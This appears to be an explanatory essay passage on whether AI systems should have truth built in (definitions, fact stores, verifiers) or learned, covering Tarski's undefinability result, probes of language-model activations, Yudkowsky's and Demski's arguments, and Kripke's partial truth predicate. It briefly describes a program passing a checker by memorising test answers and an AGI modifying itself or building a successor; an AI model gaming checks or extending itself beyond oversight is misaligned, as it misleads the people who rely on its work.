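# Built-in and learned notions of truth in AI systems: the case for and against each

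## What it means to build truth into a system or have it learned

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions or plans actions relies on statements about the world, and it generally does better when those statements are true. Its designers can build in a notion of truth, as a logical definition, a store of facts or a program that checks answers. Or they can train the system on examples and let it form its own concept of truth. Early AI programs for medical diagnosis or strategy games followed steps that people had written out, so building truth in came naturally. Most current systems learn from data, so a learned notion of truth is hard to avoid. People who compare the two approaches often misunderstand each other, mainly because they mean different things by "truth".

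### A belief, the world and the comparison between them

The Sally-Anne task, a test for small children that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith described in 1985, separates the main ideas. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a covered basket and leave the room. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to a lidded box and then leaves too. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

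Children under about four usually answer "the box", where the marble really is, while older children answer "the basket". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this change, from consistently wrong to consistently right, in children around the world, typically in the preschool years. The exact age is less settled. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies because the findings conflicted, and some experiments found three-year-olds who pass. Some researchers credit even infants with the ability.

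The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) explains the change in *The Useful Idea of Truth*. A three-year-old keeps track only of where the marble is, while a four-year-old also keeps track of where Sally believes it is and can notice when the two conflict. Sally's belief is a pattern of activity in her brain, and the marble is a plastic sphere in a box. The word "false" describes how the belief compares with the marble, not either one alone.

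The *truth condition* of a statement or belief is the way the world must be for it to be true. The truth condition of Sally's belief is that the marble is in the basket. Her belief was true until Anne moved the marble to the box, which made it false without changing anything in Sally's head.

The logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave this idea a general form, which logicians now call the *T-schema*:

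X is true if, and only if, p.

Here p stands for a sentence and X for a name of that sentence. The usual way to name a sentence is to put it in quotation marks. One instance is that the sentence "the marble is in the basket" is true if and only if the marble is in the basket. The left side is about six English words, while the right side is about a marble, so the statement is not the repetition it appears to be. Tarski's later essay *Truth and Proof* (1969) makes the difference visible by spelling a sentence out letter by letter: a string of three words, the first made of the letters S, N, O and W, and so on, is a true sentence if and only if snow is white.

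Tarski regarded each instance of the schema "'P' is true if and only if P" as a partial definition of truth, which explains what it means for one sentence to be true. He also insisted that truth is always relative to a language. For example, "10 = 1 + 1" is true in binary notation and false in decimal.

Knowing a statement's truth condition falls far short of knowing whether that condition is met. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true exactly when there is no even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes. A student can be quite sure of that equivalence and have no idea whether the conjecture is true.

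### Belief, proof, assent and acceptance

Four other things pass for truth, and each of them matters for AI because each is easier to get hold of than truth itself.

Belief is the concept closest to truth. The two seem the same when people speak of their own present beliefs, since "I believe the sky is blue, and that's true" carries about the same information as "the sky is blue". The difference becomes clear when someone considers another person's false belief, as the child does with Sally's belief that "the marble is in the basket". It also becomes clear when a prediction fails. Yudkowsky's example is a man who firmly believes he can fly. His belief may lead him to step off a cliff, but he will fall unless it is true.

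A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For instance, "q" follows from "if p, then q" and "p". The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a machine can check a proof without understanding what the sentences mean. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, everything provable is true. But not everything true is provable, as Tarski explains by an argument close to Kurt Gödel's. Given a set of true axioms for arithmetic, logicians can number the sentences of the language so that arithmetic can describe its own proofs. They can then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when G has no proof from those axioms. A proof of G would make G false, but true axioms can't prove a false sentence, so G has no proof and is therefore true.

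Assent is what people will say or write when asked. They can assent to a sentence without believing it, and the sentence may not even need a meaning. Yudkowsky imagines a literature professor who teaches that certain authors are "post-utopians", recognisable by their "colonial alienation". Students get the mark for writing "Elaine is a post-utopian" and lose it for denying this. Yudkowsky made the word up, but he allows that a word like it could pick out something real in the writing, even if the professor could not explain what. It could equally be a password handed down from teacher to student, in which case the whole class assents to a sentence that has no truth condition.

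The last is acceptance by a checker. Suppose a programmer claims "this program sorts any list of numbers", and the checker tests it on three lists whose correct orderings are known. A program that only stores those three orderings passes every test, so the checker accepts a false claim. A checker can also reject a correct program, for instance because of the layout of its output.

These distinctions make no difference for most everyday statements. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, nearly everyone believes it and assents to it, and any sensible fact-checking program accepts it. On such statements, a system that had learned to track majority opinion would behave exactly like one that tracked truth. We can distinguish the two systems only by using statements where majority opinion and truth differ. The Sally-Anne task requires Anne to move the marble for the same reason. If she left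 it alone, a child who thought only about where the marble is would also correctly say where Sally will look for it.

### Three ways to write truth in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* distinguishes the property of truth, which all true statements and no others have, from the concept, which a thinker uses in thoughts about truth, and from words such as "true". Designers can write a symbol, a list or a procedure into a system, and these serve quite different purposes. They cannot build in the property itself, because whether "the marble is in the basket" is true depends on where the marble is.

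One example is the question of whether a design for a road bridge is safe. Unless "safe" has its own truth condition, this question is no better than one about post-utopians. Here, "safe" means that the finished bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry in a storm without any part breaking.

A *truth predicate* is a symbol that applies to exactly the true sentences of some language. Tarski's easiest case is a language with just 1,000 sentences. The logician writes the instance of the T-schema for each sentence and joins the instances into one long definition: a sentence x is true if and only if either s1, and x is the sentence "s1", or s2, and x is the sentence "s2", and so on to the end of the list. Richer languages take more work, and Tarski proved that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for itself. In the bridge example, "the design is safe" is true if and only if the design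 is safe, which tells an engineer nothing about the bridge. Tarski wrote that a definition of truth is no test for truth, and only geometry can settle whether the three bisectors of a triangle always meet in one point. The predicate adds generality, because it lets a system represent "every sentence in the survey report is true" before receiving the report, and then draw on whatever the report contains.

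A *store of facts* is a collection of statements that the designers have entered as true. For the bridge, it might hold the strength of a grade of steel, the bearing capacity of the soil and the highest wind on record at the site. It might also hold engineers' verdict on the design if they have already assessed it, but a new design has no verdict to look up. Entries can also go out of date. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a variant of the Sally-Anne task, introduced by Debbie Zaitchik in 1990, in which Sally photographs the ball in the basket before Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph still shows the ball in the basket after Anne moves it, and an entry for the steel's strength likewise stays the same after the steel rusts.

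A *verifier* is a fixed program that accepts or rejects an answer. Here it could calculate from the drawings the stress in each part under a list of loads, and accept the design if every stress stays below the material's limit. Unlike the store, it can assess a design that nobody has seen before. But its verdict is only as reliable as the list of loads and the physics in the calculation. If the programmers left out the swaying that a steady wind can cause, the verifier will accept a bridge that such swaying would destroy. In practice an engineer would combine the two, since the verifier needs facts such as the strength of the steel, which the store can supply.

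### What training is, and two grades of learned truth

A hand-written program spells out each step. Fleuret (2022), in *Reality, Truth, and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with the basic idea of modern AI, which is to tune a program automatically until it works well on known examples. One of his examples is a program that predicts blood pressure from age. The simplest such program multiplies the age by one number and adds another. *Training* it means running it on data from people whose age and blood pressure are known, measuring the error in its predictions, and changing the two numbers to reduce that error.

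A *neural network* works the same way but has far more adjustable numbers, called weights, often billions of them. Software turns the input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. The weights usually stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict the next word in a text.

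Nobody writes "true" or "false" into the weights. If a network represents the difference at all, the place to look is its activations, where the representation may take a weaker or a stronger form.

The lower grade is an internal state that merely correlates with truth, meaning that some pattern of activations tends to differ between true and false statements. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives one reason why text alone could produce such a state. When true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false, a network that separates the two can better predict the words that follow. The pattern could still track what most writers assert rather than truth, and telling these apart again requires statements on which they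 differ.

The higher grade is a *learned concept of truth*, an internal state that formed in training, tracks whether statements are true, and is used in the system's own reasoning. Yudkowsky compares the concept of truth to the concept of sitting. A cat can sit on chairs without a general concept of sitting, but someone who wants to design a better chair needs one. Similarly, an animal can see that the sky is dark and change its mind without a concept of truth. The concept becomes useful when a thinker asks which ways of forming beliefs tend to produce true ones.

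Even in humans, good performance does not show which grade of a notion of truth someone has. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that infants can represent other people's beliefs without an explicit concept of truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If he is right, a child might pass a task like Sally-Anne without one.

For the bridge, the lower grade supplies a score. An engineer gives a language model the statement "this design is safe", reads the activations with a probe, and gets 0.9, for example. That is some evidence if the probe has done well on similar statements about designs the engineer already knows to be safe or unsafe. But the score may only reflect how much the design resembles ones that people call safe. The higher grade would supply something closer to an engineer's judgement. The system could treat its own estimate as possibly wrong, notice that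 two conflicting soil surveys cannot both be true, and ask for a load test before the road opens. It could still be mistaken about the bridge, because a system that has the concept of truth can hold false beliefs, as people do.

### Coverage, usefulness and coherence

People use the notion of truth to look up facts, check work, choose between conflicting reports, decide whom to trust and correct their own methods. How many of these uses can a built-in definition, store of facts or verifier serve, and do the others matter in practice? The answer depends partly on whether a system needs a general concept of truth at all, which Yudkowsky considers by imagining an AI that works in isolation.

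With learned notions the question is whether what forms in training is useful and coherent. It is useful if relying on it leads to better answers or decisions than going without. *Coherence* is agreement of a system's beliefs with logic and probability, and the simplest requirement is that the probabilities of a statement and of its negation add up to one:

P(X) + P(not X) = 1.

Suppose a system gives 0.9 to "the design is safe" and 0.4 to "the design is not safe", for a total of 1.3. If the system bet according to these numbers, it would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the design is safe, and 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the system loses 30 cents either way. It might also approve or reject the same design depending on how someone words the question.

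Coherence is a weaker requirement than truth, though. A system can satisfy the equation by assigning 0.9 to a bridge standing and 0.1 to its collapsing, even if the bridge will collapse. Sally, who is sure the marble is in the basket and not in the box, is wrong but does not contradict herself. The *eventual-understanding argument* holds that enough training will give a learned system an understanding of truth that nobody specified, as many people hope. For that to happen, training would have to do more than make the system's answers consistent. It would have to favour truth over belief, assent and acceptance where they differ.

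## Whether a reasoning system needs a general concept of truth

A system can hold mostly true beliefs, and correct its false ones, without any concept of truth. Yudkowsky shows this in *The Useful Idea of Truth* by imagining an AI that works alone and never has to argue with anyone. Its designers built it to treat its beliefs and the world as two separate subjects, and never to use the word "true". He later added a note that he meant an AI that people had designed, not a large language model.

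### What an AI can do without the word "true"

It is easy to remove the word "true" from a statement about a single belief. For example, "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" gives the same information as "Jane believes the sky is blue; also, the sky is blue".

The isolated AI treats its own beliefs in the same way. When it checks its belief about the sky, it finds a 98% probability that it is daytime and cloudless, and it is quite sure that this is the figure in its memory. Separately, it expects its camera to detect blue on a cloudless day with 99.9% probability. From these two figures it can calculate that the chance of seeing blue is at least 0.98 × 0.999, or about 98%. It distinguishes these estimates from the claim that the camera will detect blue whenever it *believes* the sky is blue, so it can tell that editing its memory would not change the view from the window.

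Then someone ships the computer to another continent, where it is night. The AI expects blue, but the camera detects purple-black. The AI works out that its memory assigned a high probability to daytime when it was night outside, and it replaces the stored belief. Older children in the Sally-Anne task similarly distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is. The AI has recognised that one of its own beliefs was mistaken without needing the word "false".

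### General rules about forming beliefs

Yudkowsky answers that the AI would still be missing general rules, and he gives three examples. An accurate map of any city makes a traveller more likely to reach the airport on time. Nobody can draw an accurate map by sitting in the living room with their eyes closed. True beliefs are more likely than false ones to make correct predictions, so a thinker that raises its confidence in hypotheses that predict correctly should end up with more accurate beliefs about the world.

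Suppose an AI forms some beliefs by looking and others by assuming that today will be like yesterday, and it wants to know which method to rely on. Its records show that it assumed it was day when it was night, that it was raining when it was dry, and that the door was shut when it was open. These beliefs are about different things, but all of them were false. The AI could describe these past cases in one long sentence, but it has to decide how to form next week's beliefs, which it can't list yet. It needs the rule "beliefs formed by looking are true more often than beliefs formed by assuming", which covers beliefs it has not formed and subjects it has never considered.

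However, the designers could write such a rule into the program. In Bayesian updating, for example, a program adjusts the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the latest observation. An AI that does this follows the last of Yudkowsky's rules without being able to state it. This works as long as the designers' methods are good enough. But if the AI has to judge a method they did not foresee, such as a replacement for its own updating program, it needs a standard for comparing the old method with the new one.

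Some systems might need only a narrower standard than truth. Software that only reads a camera, for example, could compare methods by how well they predict the camera's output. Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of this standard with a photon, a particle of light, aimed at the void between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon eventually gets so far away that it can no longer affect Earth, and no future observation will show whether it still exists. People planning to send a colony ship that far would still want to know whether objects continue to exist beyond that distance, because they wouldn't launch the ship if they expected it to vanish.

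An AI can do without a general concept of truth if it uses fixed methods on familiar questions, but it probably needs one if it is supposed to improve its own reasoning.

### Truth as a device for generalising

Many philosophers think the word "true" is useful only for generalising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* (1997) explains that, on this theory, calling a statement true is no more than making that statement. For example, calling the sentence "snow is white" true is a way of calling snow white. W. V. Quine, quoted in a later version of the entry, described the truth predicate as "a device for disquotation", meaning that it cancels the quotation marks. *Deflationism and the Function of Truth* (Picollo and Schindler, 2018) names Paul Horwich and Hartry Field as the theory's most vocal defenders today.

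The word "true" is useful when a speaker can't repeat the sentences they want to endorse, as with the survey report on the bridge. Without it, someone endorsing the report before reading it would have to say that if the report contains "the steel is sound" then the steel is sound, if it contains "the soil is dry" then the soil is dry, and so on for every sentence it might contain. Shortening this to "for every x, if the report contains x, then x" does not work, because the grammar requires a whole sentence after "then", and x stands for a thing, like "it" or "the steel". Adding "is true" after the last x repairs the grammar. Prosentential theorists hold a closely related view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth*, they think that "that is true" stands in for a sentence much as the pronoun "he" stands in for "James", and adds no content of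 its own.

Yudkowsky's general rules have exactly this form, and one reader commented on *The Useful Idea of Truth* that his concept of truth was really deflationary, since he gives no account of how beliefs and reality correspond. Yudkowsky disagrees. In a comment on his own follow-up post (Yudkowsky 2012, in *Rationality*), he wrote that deflationists think they can deflate every use of "truth", and that his series of posts denies this. He thinks generalisation about how maps match territories remains after the attempt. But deflationists already regard generalisation as the main function of the word, so the two positions are closer than his comment suggests.

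They may still disagree about whether truth explains anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* calls theories "inflationary" if they hold that "is true" expresses an explanatory concept and picks out a substantive property, such as correspondence to the facts. An inflationist could say that the traveller reached the airport because the map was accurate. A deflationist could explain the same journey turn by turn. The map shows a left turn at the bridge and the road does turn left there, so a traveller who follows the map stays on the road. On this view, "the map was accurate" just sums up a series of such explanations.

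A designer can leave that dispute unsettled, because on either view the AI needs some way to generalise over beliefs whose content it doesn't know in advance. A harder question for the designer is what makes a symbol in the AI's memory be *about* the sky or the bridge. One of Yudkowsky's commenters says that correspondence theorists look for a philosophical theory of reference to explain how words connect to things, while deflationists tend to see a technical problem in the psychology of language. In one popular theory of reference, which the commenters trace to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, causes connect words to things. The word "electron" refers to electrons because a chain of events runs from electrons, through the physicists who coined the word, to the people who use it now.

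### The T-schema as a test

Tarski's T-schema does not settle whether a reasoning system needs a general concept of truth. Each instance of the schema pairs a sentence with a condition in the world. Yudkowsky originally wrote that Tarski "defined" truth through such instances, but he changed the word to "described" after a commenter objected that they are a test for definitions of truth, not a definition. A proposed definition passes if all the instances follow from it. Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski’s Convention T*, add that the full test also requires that one can prove that every truth is a sentence. Supporters of many rival theories of truth claim that their theory passes, so the T-schema does not favour any one of them.

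The commenter argues that putting all the instances together would not give a complete definition of truth, even though Tarski called each one a partial definition. The commenter compares this to defining "Emperor of Rome" by listing everyone who held the title. The list would include the right people, but a reader would not learn from it what an emperor is. It would also make it true by definition that Julius Caesar could never have been emperor, although he easily might have been.

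The commenter's other example is a language in which "snow is white" means that grass is green. Even in this language, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but only because snow happens to be white and grass happens to be green. If grass were red and snow stayed white, "snow is white" would be false in this language even though snow was white.

The same thing could happen to the isolated AI. Suppose its designers label a memory cell SKY-BLUE and write into the program that SKY-BLUE is true if and only if the sky is blue. Suppose also that they wired the camera so that the cell actually records whether it is light outside. The cell's meaning depends on that wiring, not on the line in the program. In a cloudless desert, the line would look correct day and night. If the computer were then moved to a rainy city, the line would fail on the first overcast morning, when it is light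 outside but the sky is not blue.

### Demski's argument for representing truth

The AI researcher Abram Demski once held a much stronger view, that researchers had to solve problems about truth and the foundations of mathematics before they could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI as versatile as a person. He sets out the argument in his blog post *Truth and AI* (2012), as something he used to believe:

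1. With enough processing power and training, an AGI should be able to learn any concept that humans can learn.
2. To learn a concept, a system must be able to represent it.
3. So if a system's internal representation cannot express some concept, even in principle, its designers should extend the representation.

Demski called this requirement "expressive completeness". But Tarski proved that no sufficiently rich language can define its own truth. Whatever internal language the designers choose, it can't express the concept of its own meaning, and extending it produces a language with the same kind of gap. This also seemed to imply that people could never work out the logic they think in, and would only understand weaker ones. For some time Demski hoped to find a loophole in the assumptions of the theorems.

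### Whether people represent truth in full

The first premise covers only concepts that humans can learn, so it matters what concept of truth humans have. English speakers apply the word "true" to any English sentence, including sentences about truth. The lecture notes *Tarski's theory of truth* list this among the obstacles to using Tarski's methods on ordinary speech: natural languages seem to be "semantically closed", meaning that they contain their own word for truth. People can therefore say "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Most people keep using the word "true" anyway, because their concept works for nearly every sentence and fails only on a few odd ones. The first premise therefore gives no reason to demand that an AI have the complete and consistent concept that Tarski proved impossible, since humans don't have it either.

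The premise still has some force. Engineers whose language is richer than the AI's can define truth for the AI's language, which gives them a concept that humans can learn but the AI can't express. They could add this concept to the AI's language, but the enlarged language would have its own notion of truth, which the engineers could also define, and so on. Logicians call the resulting series of languages the Tarski hierarchy. To satisfy the premise, the AI would need to be able to keep extending its own language, because no single addition would be enough.

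Humans appear to be able to invent richer languages without first working inside some "super" language. A commenter makes this point in *Tarski's truth sentences and MIRI's AI*, a forum discussion about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's hopes of proving that a self-improving AI would be safe. The commenter thinks the brain does this by inexact, probabilistic means, of a kind that machine learning also uses. That explanation is a guess, but the point about humans seems right, since logicians did come up with the hierarchy of languages.

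Demski (2009) had proposed something similar on a mailing list, in *self-referential probability theory*. He suggested that no rational system can fully understand itself, but that this is acceptable because it can learn about itself. Learning changes the system slightly, which gives it something new to learn, so it never finishes. He wanted such a system to reason with probabilities, which cope better with self-reference than plain truth and falsity do. One example is the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system gives it 0.3, the sentence is true and the system has underestimated it, which is a mistake but not a contradiction. Demski had at first expected a paradox here, but another list member, Matthias Heger, showed him that his argument failed because one cannot reason from "X" to "X has probability 1".

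In the same discussion, Demski doubted whether human beliefs about mathematics have any better foundation. No program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yudkowsky had pointed out to him that a system that assigns probabilities to such questions by a computable method will therefore get some terrible surprises, when a program it was almost certain would run for ever stops. Demski suspected that evolution had left people in the same position, because natural selection would not favour a mind that could tell a mathematical truth from a statement that only goes wrong after more than a lifetime of calculation. He mentioned the belief that ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics, is free of contradictions, which seems reasonable because people have used the axioms for a long time without finding one.

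### Getting by with part of the concept

If people manage with an incomplete concept of truth, an AI might too. The isolated AI needs rules about its beliefs on the weather, doors and roads, and none of those beliefs involve the concept of truth. A truth predicate for just that part of its language would be enough, and Tarski's proof doesn't rule one out. The AI would need a wider predicate only to ask whether its judgements about which beliefs are true are themselves true. In practice, a few levels of truth predicates would probably cover most of what anyone wants to say.

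Having no way at all to represent something is worse, and *Truth and AI* describes precisely what happens then. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of models of the world, gives each a starting probability, and shifts its confidence towards the models that predict well. If the correct model is in the set, the learner can find it. But Demski, who credits the argument to Wei Dai and mentions that Shane Legg also used it, shows that some model is always missing. He imagines an "evil demon" that calculates the learner's predictions and then shows the learner whichever observation the learner considers least likely. The learner can never expect what the demon will do, because the demon would then do something else.

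In such cases the learner settles on the models that are closest to reality as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

P(x) is the actual probability of an observation x, Q(x) is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible observations. Suppose a lamp flashes red, green, red, green without end, and every model available to the learner treats each flash as an independent draw with some fixed chance of red. None of these models can represent alternation, so the learner will at best settle on a 50% chance of red. The colour of each flash is certain, but the model gives it a probability of one half, so the divergence on every flash is log₂ (1/0.5), or 1 bit, however long the lamp flashes. A learner that also had an alternating model would soon predict every flash.

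Something similar could happen with truth. A learner that had no way to represent truth would settle on the nearest thing it could represent, perhaps what well-informed people usually assert. This would give the right answer for most statements, but the learner would keep making the same errors on the rest, however much data it received. Demski's post does not discuss this case. The comparison is only an analogy, but it suggests that a missing concept could go unnoticed for a long time.

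### Whether a universal computer already has every concept

A quick reply to the whole argument is that an ordinary computer with enough memory is universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can run. If having a concept amounts to running the right program, then such a computer can already represent every concept without any extension.

One commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* proposes that a belief is meaningful if someone with access to a computer that simulates the universe could write a program that reads the state of the universe and outputs whether the belief is true. Another commenter replies that this would go badly wrong if the Church–Turing thesis were false. The thesis is, roughly, that a computer can carry out any procedure that anything can carry out. If it is false, the universe may contain things that no program can simulate.

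Another difficulty, which does not depend on physics, is that no program can answer every question about which programs stop. But a computer can store the sentence "this program never stops", derive consequences from it and give it a probability. People can do little more. Representing a concept therefore can't require a procedure that decides every case, or humans would lack many of the concepts they appear to have.

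In January 2013, Demski gave the name "the problem of meaning" to the question of how people can mean more than their proofs can capture. Logicians can recast any system of proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", yet first-order logic does not seem to pin down fully what people mean by "the natural numbers". Demski had hoped that a good enough theory of truth would answer the question. A language always lacks a notion of its own truth, so adding one is a standard way to make the language stronger, and he hoped that doing so would also strengthen it in every other way that mattered.

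By 2013 he was also asking how a system could have rational beliefs about such statements. His example was Goldbach's conjecture. A system could check even numbers one at a time and, after N successes, give the conjecture a 1/N probability of being false. After 1,000 successes this probability would be 0.001, and if a counterexample turned up, it would jump to 1 and stay there. If the conjecture is true, the system's confidence in it would approach certainty, even if no proof exists. Demski called the rule very rough. It also fails for statements with several layers of "for every" and "there is", because the system may be unable to check even a single case. For simple statements, though, a system could use the rule to approach the truth without a definition of truth.

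A more serious weakness of the reply from universal computers is that a system may never learn to use the capabilities its hardware allows. Demski recognized this after changing his mind twice.

### Whether a system would extend itself

In a 2010 email to an AGI mailing list, Demski withdrew the demand for expressive completeness. He argued that richer logics allow faster reasoning and shorter notation, and that most AGI systems would notice these benefits. Even a system that could not justify the change in its original logic would move towards stronger logics in the way it worked. At worst, it could act on the outside world to modify itself or build a successor. He therefore tentatively endorsed several existing projects, including OpenCog and NARS. The best approach he could recommend was to combine good algorithms in a shared workspace and let general intelligence emerge. This is a version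 of the eventual-understanding argument, because the designers leave out a general concept of truth and expect the system to acquire it once it becomes useful.

*Truth and AI* reproduces the email and then tests its central claim on a small example. Demski imagines an agent that learns a hidden Markov model and uses it to plan for reward. Such a model represents the world as moving at random between a fixed number of unseen states, each of which makes certain observations more likely. It can't learn to match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it runs out of states for counting the open ones. Demski then gives the agent a stack, a memory where it can store symbols and retrieve them later, most recent first. The stack is enough for the agent to keep count of the brackets.

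Demski thinks the agent would not learn to use the stack. The agent takes an action only if its model predicts a benefit. Storing a symbol helps only later, when the agent retrieves it, and the agent could foresee that benefit only by following the pattern that its model can't represent. So it has no reason to store anything. He concludes that his email was probably wrong, and that "reasonable systems may reject obvious-seeming self-improvements, due to lack of imagination".

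He offers this as an informal argument about one design, without proof or experiment. An agent that sometimes stored symbols at random, then repeated whatever had come before a reward, would not have to foresee the benefit, though it might need a lot of luck to find a useful sequence. The example therefore counts against the claim that *any* sensible system will upgrade itself, though some may. It also changes how the second premise of his original argument should read. To learn a concept, a system must be able to represent it, and its learning method must also have some way to reach it.

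At the end of the post, Demski still accepts the limits that Tarski proved and still thinks a learner's set of models is always incomplete, but he is no longer confident that a system will fill the gaps by itself. He suggests looking for learning methods that would pass tests like the one with the stack, and leaves open what these might be. He does not return to his old demand that researchers solve the problem of truth first, nor does he propose hard-coding a definition of truth.

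Demski's 2025 essay *Dream, Truth, & Good* proposes training language models for truth in a separate stage. He complains that developers currently mix up three kinds of training: imitating text, getting facts right and behaving well. In his design, a model would first learn to imitate many authors, each represented by a list of numbers called an author vector. The developers would then train one special author vector to be as knowledgeable as possible, without damaging the model's ability to imitate the others. They could train several for users who disagree about standards of truth. The details would draw on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. Under this plan, the designers would build in a part devoted to truth, and training would determine what it contains.

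Demski reports no experiment, and one commenter doubts that the plan would work. Suppose a user asks the model, "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?" An author who knew everything would give the number, so a model that imitates such an author will also give a number, such as "three", and will probably be wrong. The commenter would rather have the model write as an author who knows exactly what the model itself knows. The model would then have to distinguish how many fingers there are from what it has information about. The isolated AI could already make this distinction for the sky.

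## Defining truth inside a formal language

Designers who want to build a truth predicate into an AI system cannot define it in the language the system already reasons in if that language is rich enough for arithmetic. Tarski proved this, and each known way around his proof gives up one of its assumptions.

### Tarski's proof

The language of arithmetic has names for numbers but none for sentences, so logicians give every sentence a number, much as computers store a text as a long string of digits. Claims about sentences then become claims about numbers. For example, the claim that a sentence begins with 'not' becomes a claim about the digits of that sentence's number. A sentence in quotation marks, as in 'X', stands for its number.

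The next step is the *diagonal lemma*. For any property that the language can express, the language contains a sentence that is true exactly when that sentence itself has the property. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) proves this in a few lines, using an operation that fills the blank in a formula with a number. Let sub(m, n) be the number of the sentence formed by writing n in the blank of formula m. This is a mechanical operation on digits, so arithmetic can express it.

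For a property F, take the formula F(sub(v, v)), where v marks the blank. This formula has a number too. A real one would be enormous, but suppose it is 57. Writing 57 for v gives the sentence

F(sub(57, 57)).

Here sub(57, 57) is the number of the sentence made by writing 57 in the blank of formula 57. That sentence is the one just displayed, so it is true exactly when its own number has property F, even though it doesn't contain the words "this sentence".

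Now suppose the language had a predicate True that satisfied the T-schema for every sentence. Then "not True" would also be a property that the language can express, and the diagonal lemma would supply a *liar sentence* λ:

λ if and only if not True('λ').

The T-schema has an instance for λ as well:

True('λ') if and only if λ.

Together they give "λ if and only if not λ", which is a contradiction. So the language has no such predicate.

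The proof assumes that the language can number its own sentences and express substitution, for which Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is enough. It also assumes classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false, but not both, and a T-schema that covers every sentence, including those that contain "True". The proof applies whether designers define the predicate or add it as a new symbol with axioms, and however much computing power they have.

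Campbell-Moore argues against banning sentences like λ, because the usual ways of doing so also remove useful general statements, such as "all tautologies have probability 1". Self-reference can also arise by accident, as the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out in 1975. Suppose an inspector writes "the last sentence in this file is false" and expects a colleague to add more. If the colleague never does, the inspector has written a liar sentence, and nobody could have spotted it from the wording alone.

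### A hierarchy of languages

Tarski's own solution restricts the T-schema. The bottom language doesn't contain "true". The language above it has a predicate true₀ for the bottom language's sentences, the next has true₁ for both languages below, and so on. The liar sentence for true₀ belongs to the second language, so true₀ doesn't apply to it and no contradiction follows.

A truth predicate's power depends on its axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, Tarski thought the T-schema too weak on its own. Each instance states when one particular sentence is true, but the instances don't prove the general law that for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. A proof has finite length, so it can use only finitely many instances. Those instances would also hold for a defective predicate that worked on simple sentences but didn't apply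 to any more complex ones.

Logicians therefore add general rules. A negation is true if and only if the original sentence is not, an "and" sentence is true if and only if both parts are, and a "for every" sentence is true if and only if all its instances are. If mathematical induction also covers the new predicate, the richer system can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. The axioms are true and each step of a proof preserves truth, so proofs of any length end in truths. It follows that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions, which Gödel showed it cannot prove about itself.

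So a system can define truth for a weaker one, but not for its own sentences. Kripke objected that English has a single word "true", without levels. Suppose Ana writes that everything in Ben's report is true, and Ben writes that most of Ana's report is true. Each report would have to be in a higher language than the other, which is impossible, so the hierarchy can't accommodate these ordinary statements.

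### Kripke's partly defined predicate

Kripke's alternative keeps one truth predicate but leaves it undefined for some sentences. He builds it up in stages, starting with a predicate that applies to nothing. Facts about snow determine the value of "snow is white", which then determines the value of "'snow is white' is true", and so on until no further sentence gets a value. Ana's and Ben's reports usually cause no trouble, since most of what they contain depends ultimately on facts about steel and soil. The liar sentence never gets a value, because it could get one only if it already had one.

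Kripke's method gives up part of classical logic. "λ or not λ" has no value, although classical logic counts every sentence of that form as true. The language also can't contain a predicate for "has no value", because it could then form a sentence that is true exactly when it is false or has no value, and the paradox would return. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected on more practical grounds that there is no bound on how many sentences stay undefined, and that these include many properties of interest to someone studying self-reference, as well as odd cases like the liar. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* bases a theory of probability on Kripke's method and has the same problem. For some sentences, the theory establishes only that their probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive.

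### Giving up half of the T-schema

A third approach keeps classical logic and a single truth predicate for all sentences, but weakens the rules for using that predicate. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) explains the choice with two principles. *Factivity* is the axiom that if X is true, then X. *Necessitation* is the rule that anyone who has proved X may conclude that X is true.

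Factivity and Necessitation together produce a contradiction, though each looks harmless. Logicians call this the Kaplan–Montague paradox. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ is not true". If λ is true, Factivity gives λ, which implies that λ is not true. The theory therefore proves that λ is not true. Since this is equivalent to λ, the theory also proves λ, and Necessitation yields that λ is true.

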